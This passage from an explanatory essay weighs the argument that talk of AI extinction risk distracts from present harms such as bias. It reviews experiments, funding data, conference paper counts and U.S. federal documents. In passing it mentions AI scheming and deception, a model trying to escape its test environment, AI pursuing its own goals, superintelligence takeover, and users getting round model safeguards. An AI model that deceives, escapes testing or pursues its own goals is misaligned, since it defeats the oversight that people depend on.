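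*Nature*'s editors made the same charge in June 2023 when they told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. Price replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a very crude upper limit for AI, he suggested the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which he put at about 1 in 10 million flights. Ng's illustrative chance of extinction per century happens to match that number, while the median answer in the AI Impacts survey is far above it. Price's rule helps in deciding whether a risk deserves serious study, but not in dividing money between that risk and present harms such as biased hospital software.

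### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument as two premises. The first says that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate and argue for regulating themselves.
- Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.

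The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the harms AI does today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for the four effects. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives are prominent in policy debates in many industries, and those in tobacco and energy usually played down the dangers. Companies also respond to present harms that embarrass them. In 2024 Google's chief executive called biased pictures from the company's Gemini image generator "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline.

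They also doubt the second premise, because attention and money are not always fixed. Investors' money could pay for work on both kinds of harm, and fear of extinction may lead to demands for stricter rules now. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs exist. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, so critics may not see them as neutral.

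Much of the evidence offered against this objection is that attention to present harms held steady or grew while people talked about extinction, but it might have grown faster without that talk. "Distraction" can also mean that warnings of catastrophe make the public less concerned about present harms, that they draw away money and experts, or that they take up lawmakers' time. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

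### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of distant dangers makes the public less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a fourth read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

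Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how great their impact would be. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings. Each row compares the last experiment (4,800 participants) with one of the two earlier ones (3,000 each).

| Rating | Scale | Earlier experiment | Last experiment |
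|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*Could be due to chance, after a correction for the number of tests.

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously without consistently reducing their concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they even made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms. The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment is the only result in the table that supports the distraction argument. It narrowly missed statistical significance after correction, and it did not recur in the last, larger experiment. People in that experiment thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present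 harms were more likely, whichever headlines they read.

*worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The study supports a narrower conclusion. Participants read a few headlines once and answered soon afterwards, so it cannot show the effect of years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes the distraction claim as still contested because the experiments did not test effects on political agendas, funding, expertise or regulation. Hoes was more careful than the LessWrong post, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense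 of present ones, in the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

### Money and expertise

Loi and colleagues say that Open Philanthropy has put $336 million into AI safety research. This funder grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Groups that work on present harms often have much smaller budgets. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation promised $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded to campaign against biased AI. Its grant in 2021 had been $570,000 over five years:

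2021: $570,000 ÷ 5 = $114,000 a year

2023: $1,330,000 ÷ 3 = about $443,000 a year

Ford's yearly funding for the League almost quadrupled, and the larger grant came three months after the statement about extinction. Warnings of catastrophe evidently did not deter Ford, though one cannot tell from a single grant what other funders did.

AI safety took money from work on present harms only if that money would otherwise have gone to such work, and a large difference in funding does not prove that it would have. Open Philanthropy also pays for malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, so some of its spending on AI safety might otherwise have gone to those causes. Critics have a better case when one organisation has to divide a fixed budget for AI, as a government research council might.

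Silva and Serena Oduro provide some evidence about expertise. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. The number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, or from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%. The number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, or from 4.6% to 6.0%. Ethics research thus grew as a share of the total, even though safety research grew much faster.

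The results look worse for ethics at the seven conferences that do not specialise in it, where its share fell to 4.2% in 2025, when safety had 6.4%. Silva also found that only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of this difference comes from the definitions, which usually put research on social bias under ethics, but it is still striking that none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities.

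The same data make it hard to blame talk of extinction. Only 28 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Most of the others covered subjects such as how models work internally and how to stop users getting round the models' safeguards. Silva did not count the work that many safety researchers publish on company websites and forums. Nobody knows how many of these researchers would otherwise have worked on fairness rather than, say, making chatbots faster.

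### Lawmaking

*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) describes a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the mainly hypothetical ones influential international AI initiatives discuss. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international summits naturally concentrate on global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming rather than local air pollution. This defence is weaker if international bodies neglect present harms that cross borders. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* gives the example of misinformation campaigns in Kenya, and argues that wealthy countries concerned about extinction can ignore people already suffering elsewhere. It also reports that a House of Lords committee thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and warned that they must not distract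 policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, examined 684 U.S. federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, proposed laws and executive orders. The table shows how many mentioned each of seven risks, and how many of those set out specific measures in some detail. A document can appear in several rows.

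| Risk | Mention it | Share of all documents | Give detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 | 23% | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |

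AI that pursues its own goals, the danger most often discussed in talk of extinction, came up less than half as often as discrimination. Federal officials therefore did not abandon present harms to write about rogue AI. Critics can point out that dangerous capabilities and mass harm each came up more often than discrimination. But the collection leaves out most general laws, including those that already ban discrimination whether or not an employer uses AI. Counting documents also cannot show which bills lawmakers dropped for lack of time.

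Loi and colleagues give evidence that people worried about extinction had influence in Washington. A fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich became one of the four senators who led the Insight Forums. The placement gave them access to an important senator, but they did not dominate the forums' agenda. One of the nine forums was about "doomsday scenarios", and others were about jobs, elections and privacy.

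California has passed laws on both kinds of harm. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues cite these decisions as evidence that present harms were not losing out. A year later he signed a narrower law on catastrophic risks. At the federal level, President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as safety tests, and President Trump revoked the whole order. In that case, opposition to regulation threatened protections against both kinds of harm.

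### How present harms could lead to a catastrophe

The distraction argument assumes that present harms and existential catastrophe are separate problems. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that researchers should stop treating them as separate, partly because present decisions limit what people can do later. If police forces come to depend on a biased system that nobody can inspect, a later government may find it harder to insist that people be able to inspect and correct more powerful systems.

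*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) suggests more direct connections. An existential risk factor makes it more likely that something else will destroy humanity, or leaves people less able to respond. War between great powers is the usual example, since it might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI could have a similar effect by starting an arms race or weakening governments' power over large companies. In 2021, when Australia proposed to make technology companies pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. A government that struggles to enforce a law about news may also struggle to stop a company from training a dangerous model.

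The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an accumulative one. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken society, until it collapses under a shock that it could once have survived. Suppose society faces ten severe shocks in a century, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a permanent collapse. If accumulated harms triple that chance, the risk over the century rises from about 1% to about 3%:

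1 − 0.999¹⁰ = 1.0%

1 − 0.997¹⁰ = 3.0%

Someone who cared only about preventing an existential catastrophe would then have a strong reason to reduce present harms. But these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much biased software or misinformation affects a society's chance of collapse. Societies have often recovered from corruption, propaganda and economic depression. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their connections as hypotheses, and acknowledge that AI could also help people respond to other existential risks. Present harms also matter without such a connection, since a patient who misses treatment because of a biased program has been harmed even if civilisation is safe.

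In 2023, Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher recommended assessing each risk separately from the politics of risk. Whether AI could escape human control is a different question from whether a company benefits when people talk about that danger. They warned that society may manage neither the present risks nor the distant ones if each side uses its suspicion of the other to avoid discussing the evidence.

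### Whether one policy can serve both

Lazar and colleagues want institutions that reduce existing harms and can deal with new ones as people learn more. A law requiring developers to open their models to independent testers before release would fit this description. One team could check whether a model gave worse medical advice to people who wrote in African American English, while another checked whether it tried to escape its test environment. Both teams would need access to the model, protection from lawsuits and the power to delay a release.

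Few companies address both distant dangers and present harms in their own safety rules. Silva reports that most of these rules focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set no level of discrimination at which the company has to act. An exception is Nvidia, whose rules include "unlawful discrimination at scale" and require an ethics committee to review such cases.

Even with a shared law, the two aims compete for staff. A regulator that can afford 20 testers has to decide how many will look for bias and how many for deception. Swoboda and colleagues give another example, removing biased and abusive text from training data. This may be a priority for someone concerned about present harms, but on some accounts of existential risk it would do nothing to keep a superintelligence under control. A safety measure can also cause present harm. Silva cites studies in which filters for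 toxic language worked badly for speakers of African American English, so a company that tightened its filters could silence some of the people it meant to protect.

The sharpest conflict may be over publishing a model's weights. Outside researchers can study a published model for bias without asking the developer's permission, and Silva used published models to classify the conference papers. But nobody can recall the weights if the model later proves dangerous. Developers could reduce the conflict by giving approved researchers private access. Someone independent would have to decide whom to approve, because a developer has a reason to turn away its critics.
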